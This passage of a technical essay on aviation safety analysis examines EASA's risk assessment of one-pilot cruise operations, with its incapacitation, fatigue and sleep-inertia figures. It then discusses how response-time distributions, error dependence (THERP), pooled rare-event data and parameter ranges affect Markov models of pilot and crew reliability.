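The arrangement meets the target only if q is below about 1 in 640. The autopilot, the system that detects the incapacitation and the pilot who has to wake up would together have to be more reliable than the alert crews in the 1984 simulator sessions. They would have more time, though, because an aircraft in cruise is far from the ground.

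### One pilot awake, one asleep

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study this idea, which it calls extended minimum-crew operations. Their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares it with normal two-pilot flight, using literature reviews, industry interviews, a survey with about 6,300 usable responses and two simulator experiments. In the version of the concept used in the experiments, a pilot leaves the cockpit for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and be briefed.

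The idea extends European rules that already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully, while the other flies alone. It also assumes more capable aircraft. The autopilot would fly collision-avoidance advisories, which would eliminate the slow and opposite pilot responses seen in the radar records, and the aircraft would start an emergency descent automatically if the cabin lost pressure.

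In a 1971 simulator study of two-pilot cockpits, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match this. Cameras that track eyelid closure can detect drowsiness, but may fail if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor, and pilots would probably not accept sensors attached to the body. Monitoring for unusual control inputs is of little use during cruise, when the pilot may have nothing to do for long periods. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but might miss subtle incapacitation, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

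The delay may still be tolerable if the autopilot keeps the aircraft safe. Suppose the pilot becomes unconscious just after a check, so 15 minutes pass before anyone notices, and the other pilot then needs 35 minutes to become fully alert. If an emergency that needs immediate human action arises once in 10,000 flight hours, the chance that it falls within these 50 minutes is about 1 in 12,000. This is far below the required 1 in 640, so an unrelated emergency during a pilot's sudden illness is probably not the main danger.

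The calculation fails when the two events have a common cause or when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. At 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for 15 to 30 seconds after a sudden loss of cabin pressure. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the situation and put on an oxygen mask within that time. If neither pilot managed to put on a mask in time, a single event would have incapacitated both. A partly incapacitated pilot may be confused and give the autopilot wrong instructions, so the assumption that the autopilot keeps the aircraft safe no longer holds.

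Fatigue could also be far more common than illness. In one of the simulator experiments, 80 percent of the crews reported high levels of fatigue during the one-pilot segment, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. If a pilot dozed off in one of every 1,000 segments of 150 minutes, that would be about 350 times the rate of illness that the 1 percent rule allows. An alarm may wake a dozing pilot, so dozing and illness are not equally dangerous, but the medical rate alone greatly understates how often nobody would be watching.

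People are groggy after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, and the literature suggests allowing up to 35 minutes for it. A second pilot who has been asleep is therefore a slow-starting backup, and recovery doesn't happen at a constant rate. Pilots in the experiments found it hard to keep to a fixed waiting period, especially if the waking pilot was the captain. Rutten and colleagues expect few pilots to keep to it in an emergency, and note that people overestimate how alert they are.

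The experiments did not detect that crews handled an engine fire worse after an interrupted rest than in normal two-pilot flight, although the crews reported difficulty working as a team again. This is weak reassurance, because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

**Lost cross-checks.** A pilot alone has nobody to catch a wrong setting or a poor decision. In one simulated medical emergency in the cabin, the pilot chose to divert to an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned. The 1 percent rule does not cover such errors, although they are much more frequent than sudden illness. In the earlier altitude-setting example, losing the check would make an unnoticed error about ten times as likely. An aircraft system might replace some predictable checks, but Rutten and colleagues found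 that current technology could not replace all of them.

The lone pilot may also need the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, but a segment lasts two and a half hours, and the lone pilot has to stay strapped in. A pilot who cannot wait would have to hand over to a colleague who may still be groggy.

Rutten and colleagues conclude that an equivalent level of safety for one-pilot cruise "can currently not be demonstrated". They based this on comparing scenarios, such as an engine failure or a fuel leak, and did not calculate an accident rate. The manufacturers had also not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. The lack of evidence for equivalent safety does not show that one-pilot cruise must be more dangerous.

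### Regulator, manufacturers and unions

A separate report by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, covers flights with a single pilot from takeoff to landing. EASA concluded overall that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency had already said in January 2025 that such operations would need cockpit changes.

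Aircraft manufacturers argue that modern automation already allows one pilot to manage long parts of the cruise, and that better systems, new procedures and training could make this safe. They see it as a possible step towards single-pilot flight. Its commercial appeal is that long-haul flights could carry fewer pilots. But Rutten and colleagues, who assumed that legal limits on working hours would not change, expected mostly extra costs for equipment and training. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

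Pilots' unions oppose the idea. ALPA, the largest US airline pilots' union, points out in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) that the 1 percent rule depends on a second pilot who cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000. This objection is decisive against a lone pilot with no backup. In one-pilot cruise the second pilot is still on board and would still cut the risk, but by less, depending on how quickly and reliably that pilot could take over. ALPA also notes that some pilots with medical conditions hold licences valid only alongside a qualified colleague. The rule could not justify leaving these pilots alone at the controls.

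IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told ICAO's assembly that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety, and doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. According to the magazine FLYER, the European Cockpit Association took the EASA study to mean that the plans had stalled for now. The study supports the unions' case against one-pilot cruise in today's cockpits. It does not settle IFALPA's broader claim about automation, because the researchers had too little information to evaluate the systems that manufacturers are developing.

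## How far human actions can be treated as random timed transitions

A Markov model with constant rates gives a groggy pilot the same chance of becoming fully alert in the next minute however long ago the pilot woke, although grogginess takes time to pass. Such models also assume that nothing before the current state affects what comes next, that the analyst knows the rates, and usually that people fail independently of one another. None of these assumptions holds exactly for people, and although some hardly affect the model's results, others can change them a hundredfold.

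### Three response times with the same average

Suppose a pilot takes five seconds on average to respond to a warning. If the response occurs at a constant rate, the response time has an exponential distribution. The time could instead follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve and a few responses are very slow. The average is then the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, so a median of four seconds and an average of five give σ = 0.668. The response can also be split into four stages with equal average times, such as noticing the warning, understanding it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with a constant rate of 0.8 per second.

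The chance that the pilot has not responded after 15 seconds is:

- **Exponential:** exp(−15/5) = 0.050.
- **Lognormal:** On the logarithmic scale, 15 seconds lies ln(15/4)/0.668 = 1.98 standard deviations above the median, and 2.4 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point.
- **Four stages:** Stages finish at 0.8 per second, which is 12 in 15 seconds on average, and the chance that fewer than four have finished is e⁻¹² × (1 + 12 + 12²/2 + 12³/6) = 0.0023.

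| Distribution, average 5 s | Standard deviation | Response within 1 s | No response by 15 s | No response by 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 s | 18% | 5.0% | 6 in a million |
| Lognormal | 3.75 s | 1.9% | 2.4% | 25 in a million |
| Four stages | 2.5 s | 0.9% | 0.23% | Less than 1 in a trillion |

The exponential distribution is the most pessimistic of the three at 15 seconds, but the lognormal is more pessimistic after about 43 seconds. Whether the exponential is the cautious choice therefore depends on the deadline. Its constant rate is also implausible at the start, because it implies that 18 percent of pilots would respond within one second. The collision-avoidance model that gives the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding each second has the same flaw.

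Measured response times, including drivers' reaction times, generally have the skewed shape of a lognormal distribution. Engineers who timed nuclear control-room crews in simulators first fitted Weibull curves, which can also rise to a peak, and later mostly lognormal ones. Cockpit samples are often too small to determine the shape of the distribution. The ten pilots tested by Pizziol and colleagues took between 3 and 37 seconds to make their first useful response to an autopilot disconnection. If pilots responded at a constant rate, their response times would be exponential, and the chance that none of the ten would respond in the first three seconds would be exp(−30/m), where m is the average response time in seconds. This is 5 percent for an average of 10 seconds and 22 percent for 20, so these data are only weak evidence against a constant rate.

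The average response time depends on the task. Designers allow pilots five seconds to begin responding to a collision-avoidance advisory, but several tens of seconds when a tool helps them keep their distance from other traffic. Wang and Pinto describe two laboratory laws that can predict part of the difference. Under the Hyman-Hick law, people take longer to decide when they have more choices. Under Fitts' law, the time to reach a target grows with the logarithm of its distance divided by its width, so halving a button's width adds as much time as doubling its distance. These laws can replace a guessed average, but they do not give the length of the distribution's tail.

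Some people never respond, and a curve fitted only to those who do cannot represent them. If 40 percent of pilots ignore an advisory and the rest respond at a constant rate, taking five seconds on average, 43 percent have not responded after 15 seconds. With the four-stage curve, the figure is 40 percent, so the shape of the curve hardly matters here. The analyst should first add a state for pilots who have decided not to act.

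### Extra stages and running clocks

Splitting a duration into stages keeps the model a Markov chain, so existing tools can analyse it. In the earlier race, a pilot took ten seconds on average to notice a wrong mode, and the aircraft took forty to leave its altitude. Suppose the aircraft's forty seconds consist of k equal stages. Each stage has a rate of k/40 per second, and it finishes before the pilot notices with probability (k/40) / (k/40 + 1/10) = k/(k + 4). The aircraft wins only if all k stages do so, which has probability

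(k/(k + 4))ᵏ.

The probability is 20 percent with one stage, 6.3 percent with four, 3.5 percent with ten and 2.0 percent with a hundred, approaching the 1.8 percent that applies when the aircraft takes exactly forty seconds.

The distribution of the pilot's time matters even more. If the aircraft takes exactly forty seconds and the pilot's time is lognormal, with the same average of ten seconds and a median of eight, the pilot is too late 0.8 percent of the time. If the pilot's time consists of four stages, the pilot is too late 0.009 percent of the time. The risk is about 200 times higher with a constant rate than with four stages, even though both averages stay the same.

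Splitting a duration into stages adds states to the model. The standard deviation of a total made of k equal exponential stages is 1/√k of its average, so a nearly fixed duration that varies by 10 percent needs 100 stages. When durations run at the same time, their stage counts multiply, so four stages for the pilot, four for the controller and ten for the aircraft turn one state into 160. A lognormal tail also needs extra branches, because a single row of stages makes very slow responses too rare.

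A semi-Markov model avoids the extra stages by drawing the time spent in each state from any distribution the analyst chooses, such as a fitted lognormal. However, its clock restarts at every change of state. If the aircraft changes mode while the pilot is still reading a display, the pilot's clock should keep running. The state then has to record how long the pilot has already been reading, which brings back many of the states the method was meant to eliminate.

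Many results do not depend on the shape of the time distributions. The set, check and redo procedure ends with an unnoticed wrong value 0.52 percent of the time whether a setting takes one second or ten, unless there is a deadline. The average duration of a procedure depends only on the average duration of each step and the number of times each one occurs. If a component alternates between working and failed, the long-run share of time it works depends only on the average time it spends in each state. The 95 percent availability in the five-component crew model would therefore stay the same if the recovery times had a different distribution with the same averages, but it still depends on the assumed averages being right.

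Results about deadlines and races depend much more on the assumed distribution of times. Ordinary model checking can avoid this dependence if its proof covers every order of events, because the proof then holds for any distribution. The proof about the spoilers and the gear doors is not that general, because the analysts fixed the door time and the length of the approach.

### Errors that come back

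The set, check and redo procedure treats a redo as being as reliable as the first attempt, which is wrong 5 percent of the time. But a pilot who misheard the altitude may well dial in the same wrong number again. Suppose that every redo is wrong with probability 0.5, while the check still catches 90 percent of errors. If y is the chance that a redo eventually leads to an unnoticed error, then

y = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9y), so y = 0.091,

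and the chance for the whole procedure is 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.091), or 0.91 percent. One additional state, "about to redo", is enough to represent this.

Treating each attempt as an independent random event understates the chance of repeated errors when an operator persistently misunderstands the situation. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), written for analysts who use the SPAR-H method to estimate human error in nuclear plants, distinguishes slips, where the person understands the situation but does the wrong thing, from mistakes, where the person misunderstands it. A slip does not make the next error more likely, but a mistake does.

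Suppose half of the pilot's first errors are slips, which the pilot always corrects on the redo, and half are mistakes, which the pilot repeats every time. Half of the first redos are still wrong, as before. But a pilot who keeps repeating the same wrong value will eventually get it past the check, so every mistake becomes an unnoticed error. The chance of an unnoticed error is 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or 2.75 percent, about three times the previous figure. Data on first redos alone could not distinguish the two models, because the error rate on first redos is the same in both.

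Real crews do not go on like this forever. According to Whaley and Kelly, information ends the misunderstanding if it changes how the person sees the situation. Suppose the crew ask the controller to repeat the clearance after the check has failed twice, and the answer clears up the mistake. A mistake now gets past the check with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the overall chance of an unnoticed error falls to 0.73 percent. A rule about when to ask for help therefore reduces unnoticed errors more than a fairly large improvement in the pilot's basic accuracy does.

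Interruptions can have a similar effect. Whaley and Kelly cite research on working memory, which holds about four chunks of information, and conclude that an alarm, a shift change or a visit to the toilet may make people look at a situation afresh. An interruption may also make a pilot forget a checklist item, so an analyst cannot assume that interruptions always help or always harm.

Memory can also undermine the conclusion that a crew will recover from an error. In a finite Markov chain, recovery is certain given enough time if the error state has a path to safety and the crew can't get stuck elsewhere, because they keep getting the same chance to recover. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated that an inspector on a routine walk through a plant misses something like a valve in the wrong position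 90 percent of the time. With one walk a day and a constant chance of noticing, the valve would have only a 4 percent chance of going unnoticed for 30 days.

Swain and Guttmann, however, let the same inspector's chance of noticing the valve fall each day. If it halved daily, in 81 percent of cases the inspector would never find the valve. Recovery would still be possible, but it would no longer be certain to happen eventually. Sending a different inspector would help, unless the new one shared the first one's expectations.

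### When both pilots miss the same thing

The handbook's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), includes the most widely used correction for dependence between people or tasks. If an error has probability N on its own, the formulas below give its probability when the previous person or step has failed. The last two columns apply them to two pilots who each miss a wrong setting 1 percent of the time.

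| Dependence | Formula | Second pilot misses it if the first has | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Low, moderate and high dependence move the probability that the second pilot misses the error about 5, 15 and 50 percent of the way from N to certainty. With any dependence, the second pilot's own skill matters little. Under low dependence, a second pilot with N = 0.001 still misses the error 5.1 percent of the time, compared with 6.0 percent for one with N = 0.01.

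Swain and Guttmann chose these levels by judgement. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint errors implausibly rare. They also rejected levels at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to complete dependence, because the step from zero to low dependence was too large. They called their values interim and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. Their formulas correct the obvious error of assuming independence, but Swain and Guttmann did not measure how large the correction should be.

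Swain and Guttmann give an example of how much dependence between errors can matter. A technician sets up test equipment wrongly with probability 0.01 and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. If the technician miscalibrated each instrument independently with probability 0.01, all three would be wrong once in a million times. But the bad setup affects all three, so the only protection is that the technician may become suspicious when one instrument after another needs adjusting. Swain and Guttmann assume that half of the wrong setups call for small adjustments, which the technician accepts on all three instruments 10 percent of the time, and half for large ones, accepted 0.1 percent of the time. The probability that all three are miscalibrated is then 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001), or about 1 in 2,000, which is about 500 times the figure for independent errors.

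In the set and check procedure, dependence between the two pilots' errors also matters more than the reliability of redoing a setting. With a check that misses 10 percent of errors under independence, the chance of an unnoticed wrong value rises from 0.52 percent under independence to 0.76 percent under low dependence, 1.2 percent under moderate and 2.8 percent under high. An analyst who can measure only one thing should measure how often both pilots make the same mistake.

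THERP assumes that small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, usually depend on one another. Whaley and Kelly argue that this default does not suit larger events, because whole tasks are more likely to be independent unless one wrong understanding of the situation spans both. Their example is a reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of cooling water during a shutdown. The crew isolated the leak within 17 minutes, but analysts also had to consider a crew that fails to diagnose it. This crew has 70 minutes to add water, and as the water level drops, the pumps begin to fail and alarms sound. Whaley and Kelly conclude that the alarms would correct the crew's understanding, so the task of adding water is independent of the earlier failure to diagnose the leak.

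If a crew on its own would fail to add water once in 1,000 times, high dependence would raise the failure probability to 1 in 2. The analyst's judgement about how an alarm affects a crew's beliefs can therefore change this probability 500-fold. Whaley and Kelly acknowledge that people can explain information away, and the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen descended despite an explicit order to climb. An analysis that assumes zero dependence needs evidence that crews believe the particular alarm.

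Dependence between operator and checker is expected when the checker stands at the operator's shoulder, knows and trusts the operator, and does not use a form. A cockpit cross-check is closer to these cases because airline pilots sit side by side, although many have never flown together and a checklist serves as a form.

Newer methods try to model what causes dependence instead of choosing a level. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, treats an earlier failure as a change in the conditions for the later task, and adjusts the factors that affect people's performance to match. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use a network of conditional probabilities for the same purpose. They criticise fixed levels for giving no causal explanation and for missing how stress and workload change during an accident. These methods make the reasoning easier to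 inspect, but they need more probabilities, and dependence remains a critical source of uncertainty.

If each pilot misses an error 1 percent of the time, both miss it at most 1 percent of the time, however closely their errors are linked. A second pilot therefore cannot make a missed error more likely, unless having a colleague makes the first pilot less careful.

### Rates from few events

Serious errors are rare, so even good records give only a rough estimate of their rate. The five-component model has three crew events in a year for the A-320, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.6 to 8.8 per year at 95 percent confidence. If a crew make no errors in 300 trials, the true error rate could still be 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an error. Analysts therefore pool data from many kinds of work, as the NRC did in an extensive review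 of published studies of human performance. Pooling gives more events, but from people working under different conditions.

An average over different conditions can also create dependence between people who do not influence each other. In an appendix to the handbook, the statistician R. G. Easterling proposed dividing conditions into a few categories, such as good, fair and poor, and averaging the joint probability of failure over them. Suppose each pilot misses an error with probability 0.001 in good conditions, which apply 90 percent of the time, and 0.1 in poor conditions, such as fatigue on a night flight. Each then misses 1.09 percent of errors overall. Squaring this average gives 0.00012 for both pilots, but the correct figure is

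0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010,

more than eight times as high. If the first pilot has missed an error, the conditions are probably poor, and the second pilot misses it 9 percent of the time. This is between low and moderate dependence in THERP's terms.

A model can include the crew's condition in its state, so that it moves between a rested and a tired crew, each with its own error rates. The drone mission model did this with a picture counter. Each such variable needs its own data and may not be directly measurable. Wang and Pinto list workload, trust, boredom and vigilance among these hidden states. Researchers measure workload by performance, self-ratings or bodily signals, which often disagree. Very low workload also worsens performance, so errors do not simply increase with workload. Wang and Pinto call the status of such variables controversial but consider them useful for engineering.

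When a controller or an aircraft has to act without seeing the hidden state, the right model is a partially observable Markov decision process, whose policies can use only what has been observed so far. No algorithm can solve every such problem exactly, so tools compute upper and lower bounds. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a children's game in which players collect fruit from trees before a raven arrives. In one variant, some fruit is secretly stolen at the start. The best policy wins 66.6 percent of the time with perfect information and 66.0 percent without it. Hiding the theft therefore changed the result little, but it made the analysis take much longer. Information about an operator's fatigue could matter more, because the system could use it to postpone a demanding task.

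Adaptation is harder to model because some behaviour appears only once a new policy is in use, as when the drivers learned the timing of their car's reminders. Adding states does not provide transition rates for that behaviour, so a model fitted to one policy supports only weak conclusions about another.

### Are people components?

Critics of these methods object to the idea of a failure rate for a person. According to French, a risk researcher at Manchester Business School, human reliability analysis began in the 1960s by treating people like any other component that could fail, and analysts traced the consequences through a fault tree. Erik Hollnagel, who developed CREAM, has argued that performance depends mainly on the situation and how much control people have over it, not on a fixed tendency to make errors. Bolton and colleagues preferred CREAM to first-generation methods such as THERP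 for much the same reason.

This criticism is too strong as a description of THERP. Swain and Guttmann have a section titled "The Human as a System Component", but it is part of a long chapter on what shapes performance, including stress, working hours, instructions, organisation and rewards. They also adjust probabilities for stress and experience. The criticism applies better to how these influences enter the calculation. In THERP, context multiplies an error probability that belongs to the task, while Hollnagel argues that little of that probability remains without the context. Yet CREAM also produces a number for each step, so an analyst using either method needs a stable relation between conditions and errors.

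Modellers reply that the numbers only have to be good enough for comparisons, as Bolton and colleagues argued for their cash machines. Swain and Guttmann considered their probabilities adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. This defence fails when one of the designs changes how people think about the task, as swapping the fruit-sorting keys did.

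The dispute is easier to settle one kind of action at a time. Reading a display or pressing a familiar button is brief and frequent, and people can repeat it hundreds of times in a simulator. Within the conditions those trials covered, the observed frequency of errors can be used much like a component's failure rate. But deciding whether to trust a controller or a warning system depends on what the person believes is happening. No one could have estimated a rate for the Tupolev's crew or their instructor, because neither had a record of similar decisions. An analyst does better to treat the outcome of such a decision as a choice and examine each alternative.

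### Ranges instead of numbers

If the analyst cannot defend a single probability, the model can use a range. Volk and colleagues show how much this can affect a result. In the ordinary version of the fruit game, each face of the die has a probability of 1/6, and good players win 63 percent of the time. When each face can have any probability from 5/36 to 7/36, the chance of winning lies between 43 and 80 percent. This change of 1/36, only a sixth of the original probability, mattered much more than the players' strategy. Estimates of human error often differ by much more, sometimes several-fold.

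The same calculation is possible by hand for the set, check and redo procedure. If the pilot makes an error with probability p and the check misses it with probability m, the procedure ends with an unnoticed error with probability

x = pm / (1 − p + pm).

Since x grows with both p and m, it is lowest when both are at their lowest values and highest when both are at their highest. If p lies between 0.02 and 0.10 and m between 0.05 and 0.30, x lies between 0.10 and 3.2 percent. This range is wide, but it may be enough to show that a procedure meets a modest target or misses a strict one.

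However, overlapping ranges can hide the fact that one procedure is always better. Without the check, the chance of an unnoticed error is p, which lies between 2 and 10 percent. This overlaps with the range for the procedure with the check. But the same pilot makes the same errors in both procedures, so p has the same value in both, and x is smaller than p as long as m is below 1. A parametric model preserves this link by keeping p and m as symbols, so it can be used to prove such comparisons for all values at once.

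Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, explain why large models with unknown parameters are difficult to analyse. Analysts can efficiently compute the highest or lowest probability of reaching a given state in an ordinary Markov decision process, where the transition probabilities are fixed. By contrast, deciding whether any parameter values meet a requirement is NP-hard, and no efficient method is known for such problems. Checking that all values meet the requirement is the complementary problem, since it means showing that no value violates it. Analysis is much easier if the result only rises or only falls as a parameter grows, because the analyst needs to check only the ends of the parameter's range.

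Mertens and colleagues prove rules for establishing this from the parts of a system instead of the whole. They also show how to combine guarantees, using an example in which a sender has collisions less than 10 percent of the time. Given that guarantee, the channel broadcasts the message at least 80 percent of the time, and given the channel's guarantee, the receiver gets the message at least 70 percent of the time. Each guarantee holds for every parameter value in the region considered, so the final one does too, without anyone having to build the combined model. A controller, a radio and a crew would fit the same pattern, but someone would still have to justify the guarantee for the crew.

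Even a comparison that holds for all parameter values depends on the structure of the model. The proof that the check always helps assumes no false alarms. Suppose the check catches only half of the errors and rejects 10 percent of correct values, and a flustered pilot gets each redo wrong half of the time. An unnoticed error then occurs 6.8 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without any check. Varying p and m would not reveal this, because the original model has no path in which a correct value is rejected and then redone wrongly.

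The last option is to assign no probabilities to people's decisions and look for the worst case. This needs no data, and the guarantee holds whatever the person's memory, mood or habits, as long as they act within the rules of the model. But an unrestricted person can defeat almost any procedure, as the drone operator who could choose every road did. To get a useful answer, the analyst has to limit what the person can do, for example to two miscommunications or a ten-second delay. The guarantee then covers only crews who stay within those limits, and data from simulators and real flights can show how often they do.
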